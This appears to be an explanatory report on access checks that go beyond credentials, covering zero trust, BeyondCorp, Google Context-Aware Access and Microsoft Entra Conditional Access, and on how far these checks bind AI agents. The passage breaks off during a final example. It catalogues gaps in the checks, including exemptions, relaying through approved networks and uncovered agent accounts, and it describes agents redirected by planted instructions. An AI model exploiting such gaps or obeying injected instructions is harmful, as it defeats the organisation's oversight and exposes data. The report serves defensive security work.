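# Access checks that do not rest on credentials alone, and how far they bind AI agents

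## What an access check can look at besides a credential

Access control decides which requests a computer system carries out and which it refuses. Most of it rests on credentials, which are secret or signed items, such as passwords, keys and tokens, that a system accepts as proof of a right to enter. A credential shows that someone received that right at some point, but not who holds the credential now or on what machine, so someone who steals it can use it.

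Many organisations add checks that can reject a request even when its credential is valid. These checks may be based on the computer that sent the request, its network address, or what the account has done since it signed in. AI agents (AI models that act on computer systems by calling tools) now face the same checks, but they often run on a computer or cloud service that the organisation had already approved, so a check on where a request comes from will pass whatever the agent is asking for.

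### Authentication, authorisation and bearer tokens

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the request is permitted. An employee can type the right password and still not be allowed to open the payroll file.

Web services commonly settle both matters early and record the result in a token. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard, a program first gets the data owner's approval. It exchanges that approval for an access token at an authorisation server, then presents the token to the server that holds the data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the rules for one type, the bearer token. Anyone who has such a token can use it as any other holder can, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The receiving server checks that the token is genuine, still in force and broad enough in scope to cover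 the request, but not which machine sent it. If a thief copies the token from a log file on an office laptop and pastes it into a program in another country, the server treats the second program as it treated the first until the token expires. The paper's sample response gives the token a lifetime of 3,600 seconds.

The standard protects tokens mainly by keeping them secret. It requires encryption in transit and advises against putting tokens in web addresses, which often end up in logs. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* gives draft recommendations for US agencies and cloud providers. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems* describes the draft as a warning that weak protection, validation and revocation of tokens still pose a serious risk. One technical fix is the sender-constrained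 token, which works only with a private key that its rightful client holds.

### Device, network and session checks

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account of how the other checks fit together, and it includes an example of each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as SP 800-207.

A device check tests whether a request comes from a known computer in an acceptable state. A company might refuse a laptop whose operating system lacks current patches. Google built its BeyondCorp access system around such checks. A network check tests the address or network a request comes from, and a rule might deny access from overseas addresses. Session context covers how long the current session has lasted, any risk signals and the account's earlier actions. Rose and colleagues describe a hypothetical human resources employee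 who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day; a system tracking this may raise an alert when the count suddenly passes 100.

In practice, a device check often tests a second credential, such as a certificate whose private key is stored on the laptop. The system has to verify that the laptop belongs to the company, and Rose and colleagues want it to do so using "enterprise-issued credentials", because a machine can fake simpler identifiers such as its network hardware address. If the private key is an ordinary file, malware that can steal the token can probably steal the key too.

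The key to a virtual private network (VPN), which lets a remote computer join the company's network, can also be copied. A key copied to a rented server gives that server an approved address. A network address is not secret, but a thief can use an approved one by relaying traffic through a computer already inside the network. Session checks don't require a secret either, and an intruder who imitates the owner's habits can get past them.

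Access checks vary in how much they depend on credentials, and a useful way to compare them is by how much more an attacker who already has the token must copy or imitate. A key that never leaves the hardware makes this much harder. Attestation instead uses signed evidence to check what software is running on a machine.

### The decision path in SP 800-207

"Zero trust" is the name for a family of security designs in which no request earns trust merely from its network location or from who owns the device. The older approach put a strong perimeter around the company network and gave anyone inside it broad access, so an attacker who got through could move about freely. SP 800-207 replaces the single perimeter with a decision in front of each resource. In its laptop scenario the path runs like this:

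1. An employee's company laptop asks for a human resources database. A small program on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to a component called the policy administrator. (Rose and colleagues call the program a "device agent"; it has nothing to do with AI.)
2. The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine, which makes the decision. The two components together form the policy decision point.
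3. The policy engine compares the request with what it knows about the account, the recorded and observed state of the laptop, the database's own requirements and current reports of attacks.
4. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator configures the enforcement point, the component that lets a request through or stops it. Here the enforcement point has two halves, the program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The administrator may send them an address, a port number and a session key.
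5. The two halves connect and encrypted data flows. The policy administrator closes the connection when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate.

In step 3, the organisation can require a request to meet every condition on a list, or it can add up a weighted score and grant access above a threshold, perhaps allowing a file to be read but not changed when the score falls short. It can also judge each request alone or in light of recent history. Judging requests alone is faster, but Rose and colleagues concede that an attack can then go unnoticed if it stays within the account's permitted role.

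The enforcement point cannot apply policy to anything beyond its own position in the flow of traffic. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind it to an airport departure lounge, where staff and passengers are all trusted because they passed the same checkpoint. They recommend moving checkpoints closer to each resource to keep each trusted area small.

### At sign-in or at every request

A check can run once, when a session begins, or again on each request, and this timing affects what someone can do with a stolen token. If a service inspects a laptop at sign-in, issues a bearer token and never checks the laptop again, a thief can use that token on any device.

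SP 800-207 leans towards repeated checks but does not strictly require them. It defines zero trust in terms of "per request" access decisions, and it warns organisations not to treat every later request as valid because the first login succeeded. Yet one of its basic tenets is that access is granted per session, and it allows the evaluation of trust to have happened only "sometime recently". Another tenet calls for continual monitoring, with fresh authentication when policy requires it, such as after a set time or when the account asks for a new resource or behaves oddly. Constant prompting would wear people out, so the publication leaves each organisation to balance security against usability. Two systems can therefore both follow it and differ widely in how long a stolen token stays useful.

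The design of the enforcement point also limits how often an organisation can check a device. If visitors connect through a web portal without installing anything, the organisation can examine each device when it connects but may not be able to monitor it afterwards.

### Where an agent's tools run, and in whose name

Rose and colleagues call the party making a request the "subject", and they define the word to include applications and other non-human entities as well as people. An AI agent fits this definition but fits their examples less well. The laptop scenario assumes a user at a device, and so do the illustrations of suspicious behaviour, such as the accountant who tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar location. Odd hours and unusual volumes are informative about people, but an agent may have good reason to work at three in the morning and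 read 500 records in a minute. An organisation that wants to use these signals therefore has to work out what is normal for agents.

An agent's location is also harder to determine than an employee's. The model that chooses the next step and the tools that carry it out may run in different places. Nexilume Research's *Nexus* (2026), a paper on a platform for running agents, gives the example of a reporting agent that processes files on a workstation, uses a hosted model to write the report and submits it through an app on the user's phone. For access checks, the machine that matters is the one that sends the request to the protected resource.

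- **An employee's computer.** The agent's requests leave from a device the organisation manages and, in the office or over the VPN, from an approved address. Device and network checks see what they would see if the employee were typing.
- **The organisation's own servers.** The address is again an approved one. There may be no laptop to inspect and no person present to answer a second login prompt, so the check falls back on whatever identifies the server or the program.
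- **A vendor's cloud.** The organisation usually cannot install its own checking software there. It can accept the vendor's addresses, which makes the vendor's cloud part of its approved infrastructure, or it can exempt the connection from the device check.

The agent also needs an account to act under, which may be its own identity or delegated access that lets it act with a person's rights. Under delegated access, a service that receives only the person's token cannot reliably tell the agent's requests from the person's. A separate identity allows the service to distinguish them and lets the organisation give the agent fewer rights, but it does not guarantee a stricter login. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that a software agent may face weaker authentication requirements than a person doing the same administrative work, such as a simple key where the person would need a second factor.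 They called how such agents authenticate "an open issue".

NIST was still collecting answers six years later, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked industry how zero-trust principles could apply to agents, how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The last question matters for device checks because an agent identity that isn't tied to hardware can be used from any device. The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, whose page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists it as still soliciting comments. The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". In a post based on the comments so far, NIST argues that many of the difficulties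 are decades-old problems in identity management.

A system can also tie permission to both the device and the action. *Nexus* binds each of an agent's actions to a caller, a chosen device and a set of permitted operations, and on some paths checks the permission again just before the action runs. In six test runs, the researchers withdrew permission after an authorised read, and the platform blocked the next write each time. Six runs of a company's own product are weak evidence, but a check made only at sign-in would have allowed those writes.

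### One token in two places

Suppose an agent runs on a human resources employee's managed laptop in the office and holds a bearer token that gives access to staff records for an hour. A thief copies the token to a rented server abroad. The company could have any of the following checks in place.

| Check | Token used from the managed laptop | Same token used from the rented server |
|---|---|---|
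| Token only | Admitted | Admitted |
| Device check at sign-in only | Admitted | Admitted, because the laptop passed before the theft |
| Device check at every request | Admitted | Refused, unless the thief also has the laptop's device key |
| Network check at every request | Admitted | Refused, unless the thief has a VPN key or relays through an office computer |
| Session check on the number of records | Admitted until the count looks abnormal | Admitted until the count looks abnormal |

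If there is no thief, but the agent on the laptop reads a document containing hidden instructions and starts collecting records for an outsider, the laptop column does not change. The device is still the right one and the address is still the office's. Only the session check might detect the collection, and only if the agent takes enough records to stand out.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that someone with both the credentials and the company computer of a human resources employee may still get into the staff database. A good zero-trust design should keep that person out of systems the employee never uses, and a check that considers recent history is more likely to catch them, but they can still do whatever the account is ordinarily used for. Rose and colleagues add that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing the job for them.

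*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), on agents in high-performance computing, calls checks of identity and context "necessary but insufficient", because hostile input can push a correctly authenticated agent outside its task. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates establishing who is acting from deciding whether that actor should perform a particular operation now, and notes that a credential can remain valid after a security incident has made it unsafe to use. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish access control, which governs what data a system may reach, from action control, which applies when the system acts.

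A company can therefore run a very good device check at every request and still have no protection against an agent that goes wrong on its approved laptop. Two separate questions apply to any access system that an agent meets: does the check stop someone from using a credential copied elsewhere, and does it stop misuse from the approved place?

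## Google's device-based access: BeyondCorp and Context-Aware Access

Google has built two systems that can refuse a valid password because of the computer it was sent from. BeyondCorp controls how Google's own staff reach internal applications. Context-Aware Access lets customers of Google Workspace, which includes email, calendar and document services, set similar rules for their staff. BeyondCorp gives stronger protection against a copied credential because it checks the device at every request, while Context-Aware Access checks continuously for some applications and only at sign-in for others. Context-Aware Access also lets administrators exempt applications they trust, and an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud is likely to need such an exemption.

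### Why Google stopped trusting its internal network

*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) compares the older perimeter design to a castle with thick walls, a moat and one guarded gate. Ward and Beyer object that this design gives an intruder who gets inside too much freedom. They also object that the perimeter no longer enclosed much of what it was meant to protect, since employees were working away from the office on many kinds of device and companies were moving applications to cloud services.

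Ward and Beyer write that Google's own experience had disproved the belief that an internal network is safe, though they describe no attack and give no figures. Their remedy is to assume the internal network is as dangerous as the public Internet. Google began putting its internal applications on the Internet behind a common checkpoint and moving office computers to an "unprivileged" network that connects only to the Internet and a few basic services. An engineer in a Google building then goes through the same checks as one in a hotel, and neither needs a VPN. Access rules can still take location into account, but an address inside Google no longer grants access by itself.

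### One request through BeyondCorp

The system depends on a device inventory, a database of the computers Google has bought and manages. Only these computers can reach internal applications. Each has its own certificate, held in a Trusted Platform Module (a protected store for keys, in hardware or software) or in another store Google has vetted. The system uses the certificate to look up the computer's inventory record, but the certificate doesn't itself grant access.

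A follow-up paper, also titled *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), describes how software called the Trust Inferer uses these records to place each device in a trust tier. Every application has a minimum tier that a device must meet to gain access. A high tier might require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and working management software. A laptop missing some minor patches can drop to a middle tier and lose access to some business applications, while one with a reported infection may have access only to the services that repair it.

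Ward and Beyer follow an engineer who opens Google's code review application on a company laptop:

1. The laptop sends the request to the access proxy, an Internet-facing server in front of the internal applications, and presents its device certificate.
2. The proxy doesn't recognise the user and redirects the browser to Google's single sign-on system.
3. The engineer signs in with a primary credential and a second factor, receives a token and returns to the proxy.
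4. The proxy now has a certificate that identifies the laptop and a token that identifies the engineer.
5. The access control engine, which makes the decision, applies the rule for this application. It confirms that the user belongs to the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level, and that the laptop is a managed device in good standing and also has a sufficient trust level.
6. If all of these checks pass, the proxy forwards the request to the application. If any fails, it refuses.

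The engine repeats its check on every request, so a stolen token should be useless without the laptop's certificate and its private key. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) says the certificate can't be cloned if the key is stored in secure hardware. Osborn and colleagues describe a second defence in case someone does copy a certificate. The inventory detects when one certificate appears on two machines whose other identifiers don't match, and it lowers their trust tiers. These changes typically reach the enforcement points in under a second.

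These protections also apply to an agent on the engineer's laptop, but the agent gets the engineer's access too. Cittadini and colleagues explain that command-line tools and background programs can use the laptop's certificate, so the proxy matches their requests to the right device. An agent started from the command line can use the same certificate, along with the token from the engineer's sign-in, so it needs no identity of its own.

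The proxy also has limited information about what a request will do. It can enforce a rule such as "devices at a low tier are not allowed to submit source code", but Cittadini and colleagues leave finer decisions, such as whether a particular user may change a particular item, to the application behind the proxy. The source-code rule would stop an agent on an outdated laptop from submitting code, but it would let an agent on an up-to-date laptop submit good and bad code alike.

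BeyondCorp did allow some requests with no person behind them. The proxy can switch off user authentication for cases such as a system that downloads security updates, which has no user to sign in. Osborn and colleagues also mention services that needed exceptions during the move to BeyondCorp. Google gave each exception an owner and an expiry date, which the software enforced.

### Access levels and endpoint verification

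In Context-Aware Access, an administrator writes a set of requirements called an access level and attaches it to an application such as Gmail. Google has started to call access levels "context conditions". Google's *Create Context-Aware Access context conditions* lists the available attributes, including the address range a request comes from, the country, the operating system and its minimum version, and whether the device is encrypted, company-owned or approved by an administrator. Google's example, *corp_access*, admits only users on encrypted, company-owned devices in the United States or Canada.

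Some settings make a policy weaker than it looks. If an administrator attaches several access levels to one application, a user has to satisfy only one of them. A newly selected level starts in monitor mode, which records whom it would block but blocks nobody. Google's *Assign Context-Aware Access levels to apps* also describes a "warn" setting, which lets the user in and shows a notification, repeated every 48 hours while they keep using the application. An agent that operates the application for an absent employee could carry on past the warning.

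An address rule needs no special software on the computer, but a device rule needs endpoint verification, a Google extension for Chrome that reports each computer's encryption status, operating system and other details. A device rule blocks Safari, Edge and Firefox because they can't prove that a device meets the requirements. An agent that controls an employee's own Chrome browser on a company laptop will pass, since the extension reports on the laptop and not on who is controlling it. If the agent's browser runs on a cloud machine instead, there is no company laptop for the extension to report on.

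Endpoint verification collects information but doesn't deny anyone access by itself. Google's *Turn endpoint verification on or off* warns that devices an administrator has blocked or not yet approved can still reach work data unless an access level forbids it. An administrator can set a certificate requirement closer to BeyondCorp's, but has to write it in the Advanced mode of Context-Aware Access.

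Context-Aware Access applies only to users on certain Workspace editions. Users on other editions have access as usual, even if the policy covers their whole department. An organisation that gives an agent its own user account on a cheaper, unsupported edition would therefore unintentionally exempt the agent from these checks.

### When Google checks again

*Protect your business with Context-Aware Access* illustrates when Google checks an access policy with the example of a user who signs in at the office and then walks to a coffee shop. If the user is in a core Workspace service such as Gmail or Drive, Google rechecks the policy when the location changes. For applications that use SAML, a standard that lets one company's sign-in system vouch for a user to another company's application, Google checks the policy at sign-in and not again until the session ends and the user signs in once more.

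Applications that use "Sign in with Google" through OAuth are not checked continuously either. Google's *Assign Context-Aware Access levels to third-party apps* explains that the other company's application controls the session after a successful sign-in. The main product page names SAML applications as the only exception to continuous checking, so an administrator who read just that page would expect more protection than these OAuth applications get.

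| Where the agent is working | When Google checks the policy | What this means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other core services | Continuously | It can lose access during a task if the device or location stops meeting the policy |
| Data Studio and Google Play Console | Continuously | The same |
| SAML applications | At sign-in | It can keep using a session that a person opened on an approved laptop, even after conditions change |
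| Third-party applications with "Sign in with Google" | At sign-in | The same, for as long as the application keeps the session open |

If an employee signs in to a SAML sales application at the office and then passes the session to an agent on a vendor's server, Google's policy won't stop the agent, because Google checked the employee's laptop and not the server. The sales application may have its own checks that do. BeyondCorp avoids this problem by keeping its proxy between the user and the application for the whole session, but traffic to another company's service doesn't pass through Google.

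Recent updates have brought more applications under the policy without changing this timing. In August 2025, Google's *Context-Aware Access policies can now be applied to all internal and third-party* (2025) introduced a single setting for all applications that use OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer built on OAuth. Administrators could not set a different rule for each application. In May 2026, Google's *Improving security posture with default context-aware access for all SAML applications* (2026) added a default rule for every SAML application that lacks its own, so a newly added SAML application no longer starts without one.

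In September, Google extended these policies to Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses (*Context-aware access controls are available for Gemini Enterprise in the Admin console*, 2026). Administrators can now block staff from opening it in certain regions or on insecure devices. These controls restrict who can use the AI and from where, but they don't restrict what it may do once opened.

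### Agents that connect through an API

Many programs retrieve Gmail messages through an application programming interface (API) rather than a browser. An API lets one program request data directly from another. An agent connected to someone's mailbox or files can work this way, usually with a token that the person approved.

Google extended Context-Aware Access to these connections in 2023, announcing the change in *Set Context Aware Access policies for 1P & 3P applications*. Administrators have to turn this protection on separately, and Google warns them that attaching an access level to an application does not automatically block its API. If a company restricts Gmail to encrypted laptops and leaves the API option off, an employee can't open Gmail on an unencrypted home computer, but an agent in a vendor's cloud can still read that employee's messages through the API.

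With the option on, a vendor-hosted agent should fail a device rule because it has no user device, however well the vendor protects its servers. The closest documented parallel is Google Apps Script, a service that runs small programs on Google's servers to automate Workspace tasks. Google's *Context-Aware Access FAQ* says these scripts can fail the policy because they don't run on a user's device, so Google can't validate the required security context. The FAQ's solution is to exempt each script project. Turning on API blocking for Calendar or Drive also stops Google's own Gemini app from working, because the app needs permission to use both.

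Administrators can exempt an application by marking it as trusted in a separate part of the console, then adding it to an exemption list. Marking applications as trusted is also useful on its own, because Google lets an organisation restrict a service so that users can connect only trusted applications to it.

Google's *Use cases* gives an example with temporary workers. A policy blocks access to their Drive files from outside the company network, and the administrator exempts Box, a file storage service, which can then reach Drive from anywhere. The administrator then blocks access to Gmail from outside the United States and exempts Salesforce. Exemptions apply to the whole organisational unit (usually a department), not to a single policy, so Box and Salesforce can both reach Drive and Gmail whatever the access levels require.

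An exemption granted to a scheduling agent for Calendar could therefore also lift the conditions on Drive. The agent's token would still need permission to read Drive files, but the policy would no longer check where the request came from. The exemption applies to the application regardless of which server it runs on, so a thief who could use the agent's stolen token elsewhere would face no device or network check from this policy. Google's setup steps for the list do not include an expiry date, which BeyondCorp attached to its exceptions. An administrator can cancel the department's exemptions for members of a sensitive group by writing a group policy with the exemption box unticked.

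Approving a network address is often a narrower solution. A private address rule can cover people and Apps Script projects whose traffic passes through a company's virtual private cloud, a private network on rented cloud infrastructure. Google would then reject a token copied to an unrelated server. But Google checks the network that finally sends the traffic to its servers, even if the request started in a different one, so a relay through the approved network also gets past this rule.

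Google's documentation is less clear about an agent with a service account, which belongs to a program, not a person. Google states that Context-Aware Access does not restrict service accounts' access to its APIs. On the same page, it warns that a policy on Drive can block backup and migration tools, and advises administrators to approve the tools' addresses or exempt their service accounts. The first statement makes that exemption seem unnecessary. Perhaps the warning concerns service accounts that act on behalf of users, but Google doesn't say so. An organisation would have to test its own agent to see which statement applies.

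### A person at one device

Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes the user BeyondCorp assumed as "a human at a device, acting at human speed". *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a proposal by Google staff to check individual actions, largely agrees. It lists human users and human speed among BeyondCorp's assumptions and says they are no longer sufficient.

The assumption of a single device fails most plainly for agents in the cloud, as the Apps Script errors show, but it still holds for an agent on a managed laptop. Human presence is harder to replace. Osborn and colleagues write that the more sensitive the data a device can reach, the more often Google tests whether a user is present. An agent working overnight has nobody there to complete that test. If an employee completes it and leaves the agent running, the test shows only that someone was there at the time.

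An agent's speed matters because none of the checks in the code review example counts requests, so an agent that opens a thousand files passes the same test a thousand times. The coffee shop example has a related weakness, because a change of location is what triggers a new check. An agent on a server may never move, yet the risk can change greatly when it reads a web page containing hostile instructions.

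Google's *What's new in IAM* describes a preview of its Identity-Aware Proxy for agents, which bases access decisions on the agent's identity and context. An agent can pass such checks and still do harm. In a hypothetical case from Darapaneni and colleagues, a manufacturer's purchasing agent places forty bad orders after reading an instruction planted in a vendor's catalogue page. The agent's identity is valid, its software container meets the device policy, its role permits the orders, and it places them during business hours.

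## Microsoft Entra Conditional Access applied to agents

Google's device rules have nothing to inspect when an agent runs on a server. Microsoft faces the same difficulty and handles it by giving agents their own accounts and writing separate rules for them. Microsoft Entra ID is the company's identity service, which signs people and programs in to Microsoft 365 and other applications an organisation registers with it. Within Entra, Conditional Access holds the access rules, and Entra Agent ID gives agents their accounts. The checks an agent faces depend on which kind of account it uses, and Microsoft offers no device or network check for the most basic kind.

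### Rules at the moment Entra issues a token

A Conditional Access policy is an if-then rule. Microsoft gives the example of a company that requires multifactor authentication before a user can authorise an agent to read their email. Another company might block any agent that Entra classifies as high risk.

A program requests an access token from Entra before it retrieves a file from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Each token has one subject (the account that receives it) and one audience (the resource it is meant for). Entra finds the policies that match both, tests their conditions and issues the token only if the request meets the requirements. An agent that uses three resources typically needs three tokens, and Entra can refuse each one.

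Entra applies the Conditional Access rules again each time it refreshes a token, by default after an hour. Until then, an ordinary service accepts the token without checking with Entra, so an agent that starts misbehaving two minutes after getting a token could keep using it for another 58 minutes.

Continuous access evaluation can shorten that gap. It is a standard way for Entra and the service that receives a token to keep exchanging information after Entra has issued it, so that the service can reject a token before it expires. Microsoft built it first for Exchange Online (email), SharePoint Online and Teams, and it works in two ways:

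- Entra notifies the service of certain events: someone deletes or disables the account, changes its password, turns on multifactor authentication or revokes its refresh tokens, or Entra detects a high risk that the user is compromised. A notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.
- The service keeps a copy of the organisation's rules on network addresses and compares each request with them immediately.

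When a service rejects a token, it sends back a "claim challenge" that prompts the program to request a new token, and Entra then checks all the conditions again. Because services can reject a token before it expires, Entra lets tokens last up to 28 hours. Programs that can't handle the challenge still get one-hour tokens.

The address rule can block a token copied to a rented server on its first use, but Microsoft makes an exception for companies whose traffic reaches Entra and Exchange by different routes. If a request for a new token reaches Entra from an approved address, Entra issues a one-hour token that suspends the address check at the service. A thief who also has the refresh token, the longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens, might need to relay only that one request through the company's network. Microsoft's *Strictly enforce location policies using continuous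 access evaluation (preview)* describes a stricter mode that removes the exception, but that mode suits only companies with predictable addresses.

The list of events is weak for agents because all the events concern user accounts, and none is a rise in an agent's own risk level.

### Three kinds of account

The subject of the token determines which policies apply, and an agent can be behind any of three subjects.

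Agents most commonly act on behalf of a user. The user signs in to the agent application, and the agent exchanges the user's token for a new one for another service, such as the user's mailbox. The new token's subject is still the user, but it also identifies the agent that requested it, so the mailbox service can distinguish the two if it checks the token. Entra applies Conditional Access to both the original sign-in and the token exchange.

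An agent can also use an agent identity, an account for a program that runs with no person signed in. Microsoft's example is an agent that compiles a daily report and sends it to a group of employees. Every agent identity is created from a blueprint, a template that manages its credentials. A policy on the blueprint covers all identities made from it, including future ones.

Some agents need a mailbox or a place in a Teams chat, which Microsoft 365 provides only to users. An administrator can create a user account for such an agent and link it to the agent identity. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* describes different options for agent identities and agents' user accounts. The table compares these with the options for a person's account.

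| | Agent identity | Agent's user account | Agent acting on behalf of a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy assigned to | The agent or its blueprint | The agent's user account | The person or their group |
| Risk condition | Agent risk (preview) | Agent risk (preview) | The person's risk |
| Network condition | None | Compliant network, if the agent runs on a computer with Microsoft's network client | The person's location rules |
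| Device conditions | None | Operating system and approved devices, if the agent runs on a computer | The person's device rules |
| Possible outcomes | Block only | Block, or allow only from a compliant device or network | Block, or require steps such as multifactor authentication or a compliant device |

These categories don't overlap, so it's easy to leave one out. A policy for "all users" doesn't cover agents' user accounts. If a company requires compliant devices for all users and then gives an agent a user account, the agent is exempt from that requirement. A policy for an agent identity doesn't cover the user account linked to it. It also doesn't cover the agent's work on behalf of people, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to the documentation. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request by default if no policy applies.

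The rules in the delegated column also restrict agents less than they appear to. As with Google's SAML applications, a device rule checks the computer the person signed in from, not the vendor's server where the agent may be running. An IP address rule might detect that the agent is running elsewhere once its own requests reach Exchange. The company would then have to approve the vendor's addresses, which other customers' agents may share.

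An ordinary program can face stricter checks than an agent. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* (2026), a set of notes for a research project, records that a company can limit many of its own programs' accounts to a list of network addresses. Conditional Access offers no such limit for agent identities, so a program that moves from the older kind of account to an agent identity can lose this safeguard. Microsoft started moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, to Agent ID in August 2026, and the change log *Conditional Access* dates the first automatic migrations to September.

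### How device and network checks arrived in 2026

Conditional Access for agents entered public preview in November 2025 (*What's New in Entra ID for November 2025*, 2025). Two months later, Farooque (2026), in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, listed many controls that didn't work for agents, including device compliance, location conditions, session controls and multifactor authentication. Administrators could only block access, both for agent identities and for agents' user accounts. Farooque, who works at Microsoft, explained that agents can't answer prompts, use biometrics or run on compliant devices.

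In March, the research notes also listed agent risk as the only condition and blocking as the only control. In May, Microsoft still offered a single scope for all agents acting as users, with a policy to block those at risk.

By early June, the documentation included device and network controls for agents' user accounts. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) shows that on 3 June Microsoft added step-by-step instructions for requiring a compliant network. The same edit scaled back some earlier wording, which had described policies for agents in the cloud, on cloud-hosted virtual machines, on users' devices and on a company's own premises. The new text described how administrators could single out agents on endpoints (physical or virtual computers), and it limited device compliance to one Microsoft product, Windows 365 Cloud PCs.

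One of Farooque's reasons was temporary, since an agent can run on a compliant device if Microsoft supplies one. But the change applies only to agents' user accounts. For agent identities, the June documentation still lists agent risk as the only condition and blocking as the only control. It lists no session controls for either kind of account.

Much of Conditional Access for agents remains in preview. The Agent ID platform became generally available in April (*General Availability* (2026)), but in June Microsoft still labelled agent risk, the targeting of agents' user accounts and the condition for where an agent runs as previews. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that Microsoft later reorganised the guides and rewrote the licence terms, but does not mention those previews ending.

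The licence terms changed more quickly. In March a company needed Microsoft 365 Copilot and a place in Microsoft's Frontier programme to use the agent features. Over the summer Microsoft added the features to two paid products, Agent 365 and Microsoft 365 E7, and told customers using them without either product that they would need a licence to continue, according to a notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft Entra*. On 7 August Microsoft changed its documentation to say that an Agent 365 licence was required, rather than needed "starting soon" (*Licensing Conditional Access* (2026)).

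To apply Conditional Access to agents, a company now needs either Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 combined with at least Entra ID P1 or Microsoft 365 E3. With the second option, rules based on agent risk require the more expensive Entra ID P2 or Microsoft 365 E5. A company that pairs Agent 365 with P1 can block agents it hasn't approved, but it can't have Entra block an approved agent whose behaviour looks suspicious.

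### Agents with no device

Microsoft distinguishes between agents that run directly in the cloud and agents that run on an endpoint. A Copilot Studio agent is the first kind and has no device to inspect. The second kind operates a desktop much as a person would, often on a Windows 365 Cloud PC for Agents. The Cloud PC is also in Microsoft's cloud, but it is a full Windows computer enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's device management service. Intune can report on its condition, so Entra can check it as it would an employee's laptop.

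For agents with their own user accounts, this device check works only on those Cloud PCs. Microsoft notes that an agent can run on any machine, but says Intune doesn't yet support enrolling other machines for this purpose. Administrators can also set a condition based on the operating system, but Microsoft warns that Entra identifies the system from information the device supplies, which a user can change.

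The compliant-network condition also requires a program on the computer, the Global Secure Access client, which sends the computer's traffic through a Microsoft service. Entra checks that a request came through that service, so a stolen token should be of little use for getting new tokens from a computer outside it. An agent running directly in the cloud has no client and can't meet the condition.

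An administrator who applies either rule to every agent's user account will therefore lock out the cloud agents, which have no way to comply. Microsoft addresses this with a condition called "agent execution environments", which can limit a policy to sessions started from an endpoint, so Entra skips the policy for agents without a device. This prevents an accidental outage, but it also means that the agents whose hardware the company knows least about face no hardware check.

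The policy's effect also depends on how Entra recognises an endpoint. Suppose a thief steals the credentials of an agent that normally runs on a Cloud PC and uses them from a rented server. If Entra treats the server as an endpoint without a compliance record, it refuses the token. If it treats the server as a cloud agent without a device, the policy doesn't apply. Microsoft's two guides to the condition don't explain how Entra distinguishes these cases. A company that knows an agent always runs on a Cloud PC could avoid the problem with a policy for that account alone that omits the condition, so that any request without a compliant device fails.

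The network setting is also easy to misconfigure. One guide lists "compliant network" as a condition that decides when a policy applies, while another uses it as a requirement for access. An administrator who selects all compliant networks as the condition and then chooses "block" would shut out exactly the agents that connect through those networks.

### What agent risk adds

Entra ID Protection calculates agent risk by comparing an agent's current activity with its past activity, and rates the risk low, medium or high. Because the rating is based on behaviour, it can change even when the machine and network haven't.

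One signal is access to unfamiliar resources. If an agent that has only ever opened sales reports requests the payroll database, an attacker may be using it to reach further than its job requires. A device check would pass that request because the agent is on its usual computer. Unfamiliar access is the signal most likely to reveal an agent that a malicious document has redirected, provided the new instructions send it to resources it doesn't normally use. An agent that leaks the sales reports it reads every day would not trigger this signal.

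Another signal is an unusual number of sign-ins, which may indicate an attacker's automated tool. But an agent can use one token for many requests, so it could copy ten thousand files in an hour without signing in more often than usual.

ID Protection also registers failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't allowed to use. Someone who has stolen an agent's credentials often doesn't know which resources they give access to and has to try several. An address check might stop that person if they're on an outside network, but not if they have taken over the agent's own server. Microsoft's pages don't agree on what each pattern means. The research notes link the reuse of stolen tokens to failed attempts, while the Microsoft recommendations link it to sign-in spikes.

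The fourth signal is the risk level of the user behind the agent. If Entra rates a user's account as risky and an agent signs in on that user's behalf, the agent's risk can rise too, even if its computer is secure, because an attacker may be using the account. But a policy that blocks risky agent identities doesn't cover delegated requests, so it wouldn't stop the requests that raised the agent's risk. To block those, the company needs a policy based on the user's risk level.

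Microsoft also uses its own intelligence about known attack patterns, and an administrator who has confirmed a compromise can set the risk to high directly. The notes don't give the risk level that the other signals produce. That level matters because Microsoft's model policy for agent identities blocks only at high risk, while its model policy for agents' user accounts also blocks at medium.

Microsoft's descriptions of these signals don't give detection rates, false-alarm rates or how long a signal takes to affect the risk level. As of March, all the detections were "offline", meaning that ID Protection makes them by analysing activity afterwards and can't use them to stop the request that triggers them. Microsoft describes the effect on users as low because "legitimate agents are unaffected", which seems optimistic. An agent given a new task will use unfamiliar resources and may sign in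 more often, and a new agent has little past behaviour for comparison. A customer can learn how often the policy would block useful work by running it in report-only mode, which logs decisions without enforcing them, but this won't show how many attacks the policy misses.

### One policy, from request to refusal

Suppose Microsoft's daily-report agent reads sales files from SharePoint each morning under its own agent identity. The company has adopted the model policy, which blocks any agent identity whose agent risk is high from accessing any resource. The administrator tried the policy in report-only mode before switching it on.

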